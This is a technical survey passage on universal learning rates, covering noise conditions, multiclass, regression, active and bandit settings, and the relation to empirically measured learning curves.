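The construction requires p_k to be larger than 16·n_k·R(n_k)², so the label's advantage over a coin toss, R(n_k)/(2p_k), is less than 1/(32·n_k·R(n_k)). If R decays more slowly than 1/n, then n·R(n) grows without limit and the labels approach fair coin tosses. For R(n) = n^(-0.6), every label that the proof pairs with a sample size n_k of at least a million is correct with probability below 0.5002.

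Massart noise rules out such labels, so with γ fixed, this construction can only give lower bounds of order 1/(γn). The uniform theory suggests that the rate really is faster for classes of finite VC dimension. If the Bayes classifier belongs to H, ERM's bound of order log(n)/n holds on every distribution with Massart noise. The constant in this bound depends on γ, which a universal rate allows.

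The bound also holds if concepts in H only approximate the Bayes classifier. With probability one, some concept then agrees with the Bayes classifier on the whole sample. Adding the classifier to H would therefore not change the lowest training error, and it would raise the VC dimension by at most one. The realizable lower bound of 1/n still applies, because perfect labels satisfy the Massart condition. The middle entry in the last column below is inferred from these results, since Hanneke and Moran do not state a theorem for this case.

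| Labels | Infinite class, no infinite Littlestone tree | Finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone tree |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | e^(-n) | 1/n |
| Massart noise, Bayes-realizable | e^(-o(n)) | between 1/n and log(n)/n (inferred) |
| Arbitrary noise | e^(-o(n)) | o(n^(-1/2)) |

The table suggests that any fixed amount of noise can rule out the exact exponential rate, while the rate slows from about 1/n to nearly 1/√n only when labels approach coin tosses. This inference does not cover classes that have infinite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, because the uniform bound fails for them. There seems to be no general classification of universal rates under either noise condition yet.

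Tsybakov's condition also helps explain the form of the super-root rate. On any single distribution without exact ties, the probability that η(x) lies within t of 1/2 tends to zero with t, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. A positive α sets a minimum speed for this convergence, and for finite VC dimension it improves the rate by a fixed power of n. Without it, the improvement over 1/√n has no guaranteed speed.

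### Exponential rates under smoothness assumptions

Several earlier results give exponential rates with noisy labels. They combine a margin, meaning that η(x) stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, with assumptions about how η varies across the instance space.

For example, suppose scores are uniform over the two intervals from 0 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 1. The correct cut-off is 0.5, and noise flips 10 percent of the labels. A learner divides the scores into ten cells of width 0.1 and takes a majority vote in each. The two cells next to the cut-off each have probability 0.056, and the other cells each have a higher probability. With 1,000 examples, the expected excess error is below one in ten million by Hoeffding's inequality, and this bound falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

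This example depends on the gap between 0.45 and 0.55. If scores filled the whole interval and the cut-off could be anywhere, the spam probability η could jump from 0.1 to 0.9 inside a cell. Massart noise would still hold, but no learner could guarantee a rate faster than 1/n. If η changes smoothly, it can't jump like this, so a margin requires a gap between the spam and the legitimate mail.

Three papers make different assumptions of this kind:

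- Vladimir Koltchinskii and Olexandra Beznosova, in *Exponential Convergence Rates in Classification* (2005), studied learners that minimize a convex loss plus a penalty on complicated functions. They proved exponential rates under a margin and conditions on the smoothness of the function to be learned.
- Jean-Yves Audibert and Alexandre Tsybakov, in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (2007), first estimated η and then predicted the label that the estimate makes more likely. With a smooth η and a density of points bounded away from zero where points occur, they obtained rates faster than 1/n under Tsybakov's condition. With a fixed margin, the same approach can give exponential rates.
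- Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, Alessandro Rudi and Francis Bach, in *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2018), studied learners that update a function after each example to reduce its squared error. Their assumptions include a margin and a target that functions from a chosen smooth family approximate well. The classification error falls exponentially although the squared error falls more slowly, because the predicted label is already correct once the estimate is on the right side of the boundary.

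These results do not contradict the near-exponential lower bound. Smoothness makes examples at common points informative about the labels of rarer points nearby. The theory of universal rates assumes no such connection between points, and in an eluder sequence the labels of earlier points never determine the next label.

### Bounds that depend on the best error

A different approach uses only the lowest error rate in the class, usually written τ. As the first section noted, the optimal uniform excess error for a fixed confidence level is then of order

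√(τd/n) + d/n.

The first term describes noise that affects only a small part of the data. Suppose labels are close to coin tosses in a region of probability 2τ and perfect elsewhere. The best error is then about τ, and the region contains about 2τn examples. The learner's excess error within the region is of order √(d/(2τn)), and multiplying by the region's probability gives order √(τd/n) overall.

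The table gives the value of the formula for d = 10, without its constants.

| τ | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.0051 | 12 times |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0011 | 18 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.00020 | 55 times |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.00010 | 100 times |

As τ falls to zero, the rate in this bound moves from 1/√n to 1/n. A hundred times more data reduces 1/√n tenfold and 1/n a hundredfold. For any fixed τ > 0, however, the 1/√n term dominates once n exceeds d/τ, so a small τ only delays the slower rate. With τ = 0.0001 and d = 10, the slower rate takes over at 100,000 examples. Learning can also be fast when τ is large. For example, Massart noise that flips 10 percent of labels has τ = 0.1 but still allows a rate of 1/n up to logarithms.

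Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that ERM, like every proper learner, misses the optimal bound by a factor of √(ln(1/τ)) on some classes, over most of the range of τ. This factor is about 2.1 for τ = 0.01 and 3.0 for τ = 0.0001. In their example, each concept must mark exactly d of about d/τ points, although no point should be marked. A proper learner therefore has to find the d points where marks add the least error, while an improper learner can mark none.

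Their own improper learner searches for two nearly optimal concepts that disagree often. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so the best error must be lower where they agree. The learner repeats this step on the region of agreement until the best error there is small enough for ERM, and trains a separate classifier for the rest. This method removes the factor √(ln(1/τ)) but multiplies the d/n term by ln⁵(n/d), which is about 200,000 when n/d = 100,000.

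*On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) removed these logarithms, but its error bound has up to 2.1τ in place of τ. The larger multiple is harmless if τ is at most of order d/n, but for τ = 0.1 the bound allows an error of 0.21 even with unlimited data.

In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues reached the optimal order for every τ. Their learner, like an earlier one by Philip Long, directs the edges of a one-inclusion graph that contains all 2^n labellings of n points, including those that no concept produces. Their new step is to prove that if a labelling differs from the nearest one in the class at r points, at most r + 120√(dr) + 7,202d edges lead away from it. When the learner predicts each label from the others, it makes one mistake for each of these edges. Dividing the bound by n gives the lowest training error in the class plus terms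 of the required order. Long's bound had 15r in place of r, so it could not guarantee an error close to the best in the class.

### Allowing slightly more than the best error

The term √(τd/n) disappears if the learner only has to compete with (1 + λ)τ for some fixed λ > 0, because

√(τd/n) ≤ λτ + d/(4λn).

If the best rule is wrong on 1 percent of messages, λ = 0.1 allows an error of 1.1 percent plus a term of order 1/n. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* studies this criterion when the constants may depend on the distribution of the points but not on the labels. Finite classes of at least three concepts have an exponential rate, infinite classes of finite VC dimension have a linear rate, and all other classes require arbitrarily slow rates. These are the same rates as with perfect labels in that model. Under the usual criterion, even a finite class in that model has only the rate 1/√n.

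For universal rates, this criterion would make every distribution with τ > 0 easy. A universally Bayes-consistent learner's error tends to a limit no higher than τ, so it eventually falls below (1 + λ)τ, and the constant can be chosen large enough to cover smaller sample sizes. The slower universal agnostic rates therefore arise only when the learner must match the best error exactly in the limit.

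## Do the same rates appear with many labels, numerical targets or chosen queries?

The theorems so far concern learners that predict one of two labels from examples they did not choose. Since 2021, researchers have changed each part of this setup, mostly for realizable data. Exponential and arbitrarily slow rates appear in most of the new settings, but the rate between them is often no longer linear.

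### Sorting mail into many folders

Suppose the filter sorts mail into folders instead of marking spam. The loss is still the probability of a wrong label. For a bounded number of folders, *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* proves that the realizable rate is again e^(-n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow. Only the definition of a trivial class changes. With ten folders, for example, a class of ten rules that each send all mail to a different folder is trivial, because one labeled email identifies the correct rule.

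In a multiclass Littlestone tree, the edges below each point carry any two different labels. Whether the concept class has an infinite tree of this kind still determines whether the rate is exponential. A Natarajan–Littlestone tree replaces the VCL tree. Each of its nodes holds a set of points with two candidate labels per point, and the concepts must produce every combination of these labels.

With infinitely many labels, the Natarajan–Littlestone tree misses some hard classes. To see how, take two messages and three folders, and suppose the class allows only these six labellings:

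| First message | Possible folders for the second |
|---|---|
| Work | Work, Home |
| Home | Home, Travel |
| Travel | Travel, Work |

Any two rows share only one folder, so no choice of two candidates per message gives all four combinations. But knowing one message's folder still leaves two possibilities for the other. Such a set is called a pseudo-cube, which is a finite set of labellings in which, for every labelling and every point, another labelling differs at that point alone. If we draw a labelling uniformly from a pseudo-cube, a learner given all the labels but one still guesses the last one wrong with probability at least 1/2. Lower bounds based on random labels need this property.

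Hanneke, Moran and Zhang therefore defined the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz–Littlestone (DSL) tree, which has a pseudo-cube at each node. With two labels, the only pseudo-cube on a set of points is the set of all labellings, so the DSL tree is the VCL tree. For countably many labels, they proved that the realizable rate is exponential if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, arbitrarily slow if it has an infinite DSL tree, and linear up to logarithmic factors otherwise. They also constructed a class that has an infinite DSL tree but no Natarajan–Littlestone tree of depth two.

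The logarithms come from the uniform theory. Let d be the dimension of the largest pseudo-cube in a class, and n the number of examples. The best uniform upper bound then available was of order d^(3/2)·log²(n)/n, while the lower bound is of order d/n. At a million examples, ln²(n) is about 190. When the number of labels is bounded, a version of the one-inclusion predictor avoids the log²(n) factor, but its bound grows with the logarithm of the number of labels.

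*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) studies online learning with countably many labels when the learner knows the points in advance, but not their labels. It proves another realizable trichotomy, based on "indifferent" versions of the trees. Some classes have an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite indifferent one, and these can be learned with a constant number of mistakes.

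### Numerical predictions and the size of an error

In regression, the target is a number, here between 0 and 1. *Universal Rates for Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) compares two losses on realizable data. The cut-off loss is the probability that a prediction is off by more than a fixed γ. The absolute loss is the average distance between the prediction and the correct value.

The rates under these losses can differ greatly. Suppose the points are positive whole numbers and a concept gives each number m the value 0 or 2^(-m). A learner memorizes the values it has seen and predicts 0 elsewhere. For γ = 0.01, only the numbers 1 to 6 can add to the cut-off loss, so this loss falls exponentially.

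Under the absolute loss, every unseen number can still add a small error. If m has probability p_m, it adds at most 2^(-m)·p_m·(1 − p_m)^n. The sum is o(1/n) for every distribution, but no faster rate holds for all distributions. When n is about 1/p_m, the number m alone can contribute an error of order 2^(-m)/n. If the probabilities p_m fall quickly enough, 2^(-m) shrinks as slowly as we like as n grows through these values.

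If 2^(-m) is replaced with 1/√m, the cut-off loss still falls exponentially for every γ, because only finitely many numbers matter. But the absolute loss now has a rate of 1/√n, and no learner can guarantee much better. A distribution can spread some probability evenly over the numbers from n to 2n. Most of them are then missing from a sample of size n, and each unseen value leaves an error of order 1/√n. The probability of these ranges must tend to zero as n grows, but can do so arbitrarily slowly.

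For the cut-off loss, Attias and colleagues proved that the rate is exponential, linear up to logarithms, or arbitrarily slow. Two trees decide which, up to a factor of two in γ:

- A γ-Littlestone tree has two labels at least γ apart below each point. If there is no infinite tree of this kind, the rate is exponential.
- A γ-OIG-Littlestone tree has a set of points and a finite set of labellings at each node. However we direct the one-inclusion graph, its predictions for some labelling must be off by more than γ on at least a third of the points. An infinite tree of this kind forces arbitrarily slow rates.

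The absolute loss has infinitely many possible rates. The rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, even if the gaps between labels can shrink towards zero. Otherwise, it is no faster than o(1/n). For every rate R for which n·R(n) never decreases, some class is learnable at rate R but not faster than o(R). No known structure determines the rate of every class. This difference between the two losses does not appear in the uniform theory, where they have the same rates.

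### Choosing which messages to label

In active learning, the learner collects unlabelled messages and chooses which ones to have labelled. The loss is again the probability of a wrong label, but n is now the number of label requests. The number of unlabelled messages can be any function of n that is fixed in advance.

For real-valued cut-offs, the learner can use binary search. It requests the label of the middle message, infers the labels on one side and continues on the other. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that log₂(m) + 1 requests are enough to label m messages, so the learner can label about a million messages with 21 requests. Binary search therefore turns the linear rate into an exponential one.

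Whole-number cut-offs allow still faster rates. The learner can sort the distinct scores in its collection and request labels for the first, second, fourth, eighth and so on until it finds spam, then use binary search. If the lowest spam score is 1,000, about 20 requests are enough to label the whole collection, however large it is. The remaining error depends only on the size of the collection, which can grow as fast as we like with n. The class therefore has "arbitrarily fast" rates, meaning that for every rate function, some learner achieves that rate.

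Binary search fails when any one of many points may be an exception. Suppose 1,000 points are equally likely, and all but one have label 0. After 500 requests, a learner still has not found the exception in half of all cases. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, describe such cases with a star tree. Its nodes hold 1, 2, 3, … labelled points, and each edge below a node flips the label of one of its points. For every finite path, some concept must match all the resulting labels. They proved that the realizable rate is:

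- Arbitrarily fast if there is no infinite Littlestone tree.
- e^(-n) if there is an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite star tree.
- o(1/n), but with rates arbitrarily close to 1/n on some distributions, if there is an infinite star tree but no infinite VCL tree.
- Arbitrarily slow if there is an infinite VCL tree.

According to Bousquet and colleagues, Hanneke proved in 2012 that every class of finite VC dimension has an active learner with error o(1/n) on every realizable distribution. The 2024 theorem extends this guarantee to all classes without an infinite VCL tree and determines when a faster rate is possible.

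The extension required a new way to combine batches. The passive learner builds a partial concept class from each batch and can train a predictor for each class on the same labelled data. A separate active learner for each class would have to request its own labels, and the number of batches grows with n. The new method instead runs one active learner, which decides whether to request a label by a vote over the partial concept classes.

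More general questions make exceptions easy to find. A learner can find one exception among 1,000 points with ten questions, by first asking whether it is among the first 500 and then continuing to halve the range. *Universal Rates for Interactive Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) allows any yes/no question about the unlabelled data. The realizable rates are then arbitrarily fast, exponential or arbitrarily slow, depending only on the Littlestone and VCL trees.

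| Class | Labelled examples | Label requests | Any yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | e^(-n) | arbitrarily fast | arbitrarily fast |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | e^(-n) | e^(-n) |
| Intervals on the real line | 1/n | e^(-n) | e^(-n) |
| Halfspaces in the plane | 1/n | o(1/n) | e^(-n) |
| All functions on the whole numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

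When the learner can request labels, intervals have a uniform rate of only 1/n, because an interval may be too short for the learner to find. On a fixed distribution, the learner eventually finds a point inside the interval, and finding each end is then a separate threshold problem.

### Learning only whether a prediction was right

With bandit feedback, the learner predicts a label for each training example and finds out only whether the prediction was correct. Suppose all mail belongs in the same folder, one of infinitely many. A learner that sees the correct labels needs only one example, but a learner with bandit feedback can try folder 1, folder 2 and so on. If the correct folder is number 500, it makes 499 mistakes and then no more. This strategy has an exponential universal rate, because the constants in a universal rate may depend on the distribution, which determines the folder's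 number, but it has no uniform rate, because that number can exceed any sample size.

Hanneke, Shaeiri and Zhang (2025) studied this problem for random examples in *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning with Bandit Feedback*. A class is universally learnable with bandit feedback exactly when it is universally learnable with full labels, as Hanneke, Shaeiri and Wang (2025) recount in *Non-Uniform Multiclass Learning with Bandit Feedback*. But no class is uniformly learnable with bandit feedback if the effective number of labels is unbounded. *For Universal Multiclass Online Learning, Bandit Feedback and Full Supervision are Equivalent* (2025) proves the corresponding equivalence for online learning and finds a similar pattern in the agnostic case.

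### Squared error without realizability

Hanneke and Moran's classification of agnostic rates covers only two labels, and *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* leaves the agnostic case for more labels to future work. For regression with squared error, *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* gives part of an agnostic theory. Finite classes again have exponential rates. Some countable classes require arbitrarily slow rates, but countable classes can be learned at a near-exponential rate on every distribution where some function in the class attains the lowest error.

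The lower bound based on eluder sequences also carries over if the values along the sequence stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1 and each witness differs from the sequence by at least a fixed amount. The infinite class of constants from the section on near-exponential rates has no such sequence, because two constants that agree at one point agree everywhere. Its rate is exactly exponential.

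The paper also shows that one learner can have both the best universal rate and the best uniform rate for a finite class of M functions. ERM has an exponential universal rate, but its uniform rate is no better than order √(log(M)/n). Averaging the functions' predictions can reduce the uniform rate to log(M)/n, because the squared error of an average is the average squared error minus the variance of the predictions. But some averaging methods never converge to the best function exponentially fast. In one example with two functions, the star estimator has an expected excess error of exactly 1/(8n), which shrinks more slowly than an exponential rate. Q-aggregation, which penalizes both the error of the averaged prediction and the average error of the individual functions, achieves both rates.

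For some countably infinite classes, no learner has both an exact exponential rate and a uniform excess error that tends to zero. If a learner's uniform excess error is of order 1/φ(n), then on some fixed distribution its probability of positive excess error is at least about e^(−cn/φ(n)) for infinitely many n. With φ(n) = √n, for example, the uniform error is of order 1/√n and the universal guarantee is about e^(−c√n). An exact exponential rate requires φ to be bounded, which keeps the uniform error from tending to zero.

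### Identifying and generating languages

In language identification, a language is a set of strings. The learner sees only strings from an unknown language and chooses a language from a countable list. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies the realizable case, in which the correct language is on the list. A near-exponential rate is possible if some method eventually settles on the correct language given any complete presentation of its strings. Otherwise, no rate that tends to zero is possible.

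*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) allows any distribution over strings. The error of a language is the probability that a new string lies outside it, and the learner's error is compared with the infimum of the errors of the languages on a list. A near-exponential rate is possible if some language on the list attains this infimum, but if none does, some lists require arbitrarily slow rates.

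Their learner considers the first f(n) languages, where f grows slowly. It outputs the last one whose sample error is more than 2/f(n) below that of every earlier language. This margin must eventually fall below the gap between the best language and the earlier ones, as with the tolerance in the near-exponential binary learner. Their lower bound is e^(-n), which leaves open whether an exact exponential rate is possible.

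This measure of error does not penalize languages that are too large, so the learner can always choose the set of all strings if it is on the list. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju also require the learner to find an optimal language with no smaller optimal language inside it. A near-exponential rate is still possible if the strings with positive probability include a "tell-tale" set for some optimal language, meaning a finite part of it that no smaller language on the list contains.

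In language generation, the learner must instead produce a new string that has positive probability. In the realizable case, every countable list of languages allows an exponential rate. With no assumption on the distribution, every learner has some distribution on which it fails with probability close to 1 at infinitely many sample sizes. For a finite list of infinite languages, an exponential rate is possible if every string of at least one language has positive probability, even if other strings do too.

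### Where the binary agnostic proof stops working

No full classification of agnostic rates seems to exist yet for many labels or for label requests. If the number of labels is bounded, a batch has finitely many labellings and the learner can try them all, which is impossible with infinitely many labels.

The binary proof also needs finitely many concepts that approximate all the others, and such a collection may not exist when there are infinitely many labels. Suppose each concept corresponds to a finite union of intervals with rational endpoints, and labels every score in that set with the set's name and every other score "none". Any label other than "none" identifies the concept, so no Littlestone tree has more than one level and the realizable rate is exponential. But if scores are uniform between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many concepts whose sets cover half the scores, and any two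 of them disagree with probability at least 1/2. No finite collection can approximate them all, so the binary construction of a target function does not carry over directly.

Extending the super-root rate to many labels poses a further problem. To reach this rate with two labels, Hanneke and Moran needed a new analysis of noisy data for partial concept classes of finite VC dimension, and a multiclass version would need a similar result for classes with bounded pseudo-cubes.

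When a learner can request labels, noise rules out arbitrarily fast rates even for two concepts. If every message is identical, unlabelled messages provide no information, and by the earlier coin argument no learner can guarantee a rate faster than exponential. For larger classes, noise also disrupts binary search, because one label no longer determines the labels on one side of it.

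## How much does a universal rate say about measured learning curves?

People who measure a learning curve usually keep the distribution fixed and vary the sample size n. To measure a uniform rate, they would have to repeat this for many distributions and keep only the largest error at each n. Bousquet and colleagues therefore argue that universal rates match practice better, and cite experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the uniform theory guarantees. But a universal rate describes a curve only as n goes to infinity, and every measurement stops at a finite n.

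### The same task with bits and with real numbers

In those experiments, reported in *Can Neural Networks Do Better Than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro trained small neural networks on two versions of one task. In the first, the input is 50 bits, and the correct label is 1 if more than half of them are 1. In the second, the input is 50 numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 if their sum exceeds 25. A network without hidden units can represent both rules, because it compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off.

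Cohn and Tesauro used training sets of 40 to 500 examples. They trained 20 networks at each size, discarded the few that failed to fit the training data, and tested the others on 2,048 new examples. They then plotted the logarithm of the error against n, which gives a straight line if the curve is exponential, and the reciprocal of the error, which gives one if the error is of order 1/n.

With real inputs, the 1/n curve fitted better than the exponential, with squared correlations of 0.996 and 0.943. With bits, the exponential fitted better. As a check, Cohn and Tesauro simulated data from each fitted curve with the measured amount of noise. For bits, the exponential fitted the measured data better than it fitted 40 percent of its simulated data sets. For the 1/n curve, the figure was 6 percent.

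A harder pair of tasks, in which one extra bit could reverse the label, gave the same contrast. With bits, the exponential fit better than 1/n (squared correlations of 0.994 and 0.940), while with real inputs 1/n fit better than the exponential (0.997 and 0.959). The result for bits was less certain this time, because the simulations did not rule out a 1/n curve.

The universal theory divides these tasks in the same way. On 50 bits, weighted sums with a cut-off give at most 2^2500 functions, so the class is finite and has an exponential rate. On real inputs, the same rules are halfspaces, which have a linear rate. Schuurmans presented his theorems as support for the experiments.

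However, the theory does not explain why the curves were already exponential at a few hundred examples. Some weighted-sum rule differs from the majority rule on one of the 2^50 possible inputs, so if all inputs are equally likely, the smallest positive error in the class is 2^(-50). The bound for finite classes is then 2^2500 · (1 − 2^(-50))^n, which falls below 1 only after about 2 × 10^18 examples.

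Other theories of the time attributed exponential curves to a gap between perfect rules and the next best ones. In their follow-up, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992), Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence of such a gap. They had suggested earlier that training might for some reason avoid nearly perfect rules. *Exponential or Polynomial Learning Curves?* (Gu and Takahashi, 2000) analysed the exponential curves with a theory that treats learning as hypothesis testing and applies to finite samples.

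The real-valued task raises a similar difficulty. A computer stores each number with finitely many digits, so strictly speaking this class was finite too, and its universal rate is exponential. But the measured curve matches 1/n, the rate for ideal real numbers. At practical sample sizes, the idealized infinite class can therefore be a better guide to the measured curve than the finite class the computer uses.

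### Curves measured more recently

Researchers do not yet seem to have compared the measured learning curves from 2025 and 2026 with universal rates, although the data to do so exist. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) provides learning curves for 28 algorithms on 265 data sets, with training sizes that start at 16 and grow by about 9 percent per step. About 14 percent of the curves rise somewhere, or fail to flatten out steadily, by a statistically significant amount. The share is 1.5 percent for decision trees, 5.3 percent for logistic regression and 37.7 percent for linear discriminant analysis.

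These irregular curves are consistent with the theorems. A universal rate bounds the error from above, and the error can go up and down as long as it stays under that bound. The optimal rates also describe the best learner for a class, and that learner may not be one of the 28 algorithms.

Power-law learning curves are also compatible with the theorems. No class has an optimal rate of n^(-0.3), for example, but a learner can still have this curve on a particular distribution, because the classification concerns what a learner can guarantee on every distribution. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed evidence that many curves resemble a power law or an exponential, but concluded that no single model fits them all. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) fits power laws to the error of neural networks as the data set grows and compares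 the exponents with its theory's predictions.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a model that shows how much the curve can depend on the distribution. In the simplest version, the learner masters each situation the first time it occurs, so its error is the probability that the next situation is new. If there are K equally likely situations, the error after n situations is (1 − 1/K)^n, which falls exponentially. If situation k instead has probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the error falls like n^(−a/(1+a)). The calculation is the same as for the memorizing learner in the second section.

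Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve does not reveal the learner's internal structure, because different mechanisms produce the same shape. The shape does not reveal the trees of the concept class either. The model leaves out generalization from one situation to another, so it illustrates this point but does not explain how neural networks learn.

A finite set of measurements can't refute a universal rate, because any finite number of points lies below C·e^(-n) if C is large enough.

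### No sample size in advance

A universal rate is not enough to determine how many examples to collect, because C and c depend on the distribution. The finite cubes, for example, have an exponential realizable rate. Each of their concepts assigns label 1 to some points of a single block and 0 to all other points. Suppose the distribution is uniform over one block of k points and every label is 1. A learner that memorizes the points with label 1 and predicts 0 elsewhere has an expected error of (1 − 1/k)^n.

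| Points in the block | Error at n = 100 | Error at n = 10,000 | Examples needed for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000027 | about 10^(-458) | 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.000045 | 4,603 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.905 | 460,515 |

Every row is an exponential curve, but for any n, a large enough block keeps the error close to 1. A different learner could do better on these all-1 labels, but some other labelling of a large enough block would give it an error of nearly 1/2.

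We can measure a classifier's error rate without knowing the constants in the universal rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 held-out examples give the error rate to within 0.043 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the distribution. We can therefore collect data until the measured error is low enough, although we can't tell from the theory how long this will take.

This reply is weaker in the agnostic setting, because excess error also depends on the lowest error in the class. Suppose a block has a million equally likely points, and a learner sees 100 examples. All 100 points are different with probability 0.995. If their labels look like coin tosses, each point may have a fixed label that was chosen by a coin toss. Some concept then has zero error, and guessing has an excess error of 1/2. It is also possible that every example gets a fresh coin toss, so no function has an error below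 1/2 and guessing has an excess error of zero. The learner cannot tell which case it is in unless a point repeats. For classes of finite VC dimension, the problem disappears with enough data, because the lowest training error then approximates the lowest true error.

### Good stretches between bad sample sizes

The lower bounds have a different weakness because they hold only at infinitely many sample sizes n, not necessarily at every large n. In the earlier slow-rate construction, the easy stretch between two hard sample sizes extended past the size of any data set anyone could collect.

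A learner with the optimal rate can still have zero error at infinitely many sample sizes. For example, thresholds with rational cut-offs can be listed so that each cut-off appears infinitely often. At sample size n, the learner outputs the nth cut-off on the list if it fits all the training data, and otherwise any cut-off that does. For a continuous distribution of scores, its expected error is at most 2/(n + 1), as for every ERM rule. But if the correct cut-off is rational, the error is zero at every n where the nth cut-off on the list is the correct one. This is useless in practice, because nobody knows which sample sizes these are.

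The lower bounds rule out any faster guarantee, but they don't imply that a practitioner will see the slow rate on a given data set or at a given sample size.

### Separating the class from the distribution

In the linear rate C/n, the constant C can depend on both the class and the distribution. *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* separates the class's effect from the distribution's. Bousquet and colleagues use trees in which every node holds d points and has one edge for each of the 2^d labellings of those points. The VCL dimension of a class is the largest d for which the class has an infinite tree of this kind, or 0 if it has no infinite Littlestone tree. The VCL dimension is never larger than the VC dimension.

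For a class of finite VCL dimension d, they proved two bounds for realizable distributions:

- Some learner has an expected error of at most 8d/n + C·e^(−cn) at every n, where only C and c depend on the distribution.
- Every learner has an expected error of at least d/(100n) at infinitely many n on some distribution.

The first term of the upper bound is like a uniform guarantee, and the second is like a universal one. For d = 0, only the exponential term remains.

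The class that combines finite cubes and real thresholds has infinite VC dimension but VCL dimension 1, so the first term is 8/n. How soon this term matters depends on the distribution. The memorizing learner's error falls below 8/n after about 6,700 examples on the all-1 block of 1,000 points, and after about 1.2 million on the block of 100,000 points.

Bousquet and colleagues describe the same idea with a "distribution-free tail", a function f that tends to zero and for which some learner has error at most f(n) on every realizable distribution once n is large enough. Only how large n must be may depend on the distribution. A class has such a tail exactly when its VCL dimension is finite.

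Some classes have a linear rate but infinite VCL dimension. One example has a mail system for each whole number k. The kth system uses k languages, each with its own real-valued cut-off for spam. Messages from different systems are different points, and each concept marks spam in only one system. For every k, the kth system gives an infinite tree with k points per node, so the VCL dimension is infinite. But once a message is labelled spam, only one system remains, and its VC dimension is k, so no infinite tree can have nodes with ever more points. The rate is therefore 1/n, but for any constant C, some distribution keeps the error above C/n for infinitely many n.

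The super-root rate in the agnostic setting also has a tail of this kind, but its bound doesn't depend on any dimension. On every distribution, √n times the excess error tends to zero, so the excess error eventually stays below 0.001/√n, whatever the class. How large n must be for this to hold again depends on the distribution.

The fine-grained lower bound also implies that unlabelled data can't improve the linear term by more than a constant factor. In the 2021 construction, the positions of the points helped determine which distribution was hard, and these positions depended on the learner. In the newer one, the distribution of the points depends only on the class, so a learner could know it exactly and still face the bound. Bousquet and colleagues acknowledge good reasons to think that unlabelled data do help in some real applications, and they leave the conflict unresolved. They also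 note that their results, like the earlier ones, do not describe the curve at any particular sample size.

### Learners that are too slow to run

The theorems concern how much information n examples contain and place no limit on a learner's computing time. The learner that Hanneke and Moran constructed for near-exponential rates tries all 2^b labellings of every batch, for every batch size b up to n/3. With 300 examples, the largest batch has 100 points and 2^100 labellings. Over all batch sizes, the procedure builds about 2.5 × 10^30 classifiers, which would take about 80 trillion years at a billion per second.

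The work would also be wasted at this sample size. If the target rate is e^(−√n), the tolerance in the comparison with larger batches exceeds 1 for every batch size. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the learner always accepts batches of a single example. Larger batches matter only with more data, and by then there are far more labellings to try. With 3,000 examples, the largest batch has 2^1000 possible labellings.

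With probability one, the target function agrees with some concept on the whole batch, so the learner could skip every labelling that no concept produces. Thresholds give at most b + 1 labellings of b different scores, which reduces the number of classifiers for 300 examples to at most 8,781. For any class of finite VC dimension, the number of labellings grows only polynomially with b, though listing them may still be slow.

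The game strategies are harder to replace. The general strategy compares ordinal dimensions, but its definition gives no method for computing them. When a simple rule can replace the strategy, as with whole-number cut-offs and perfect labels, the learner may need only one pass through the data.
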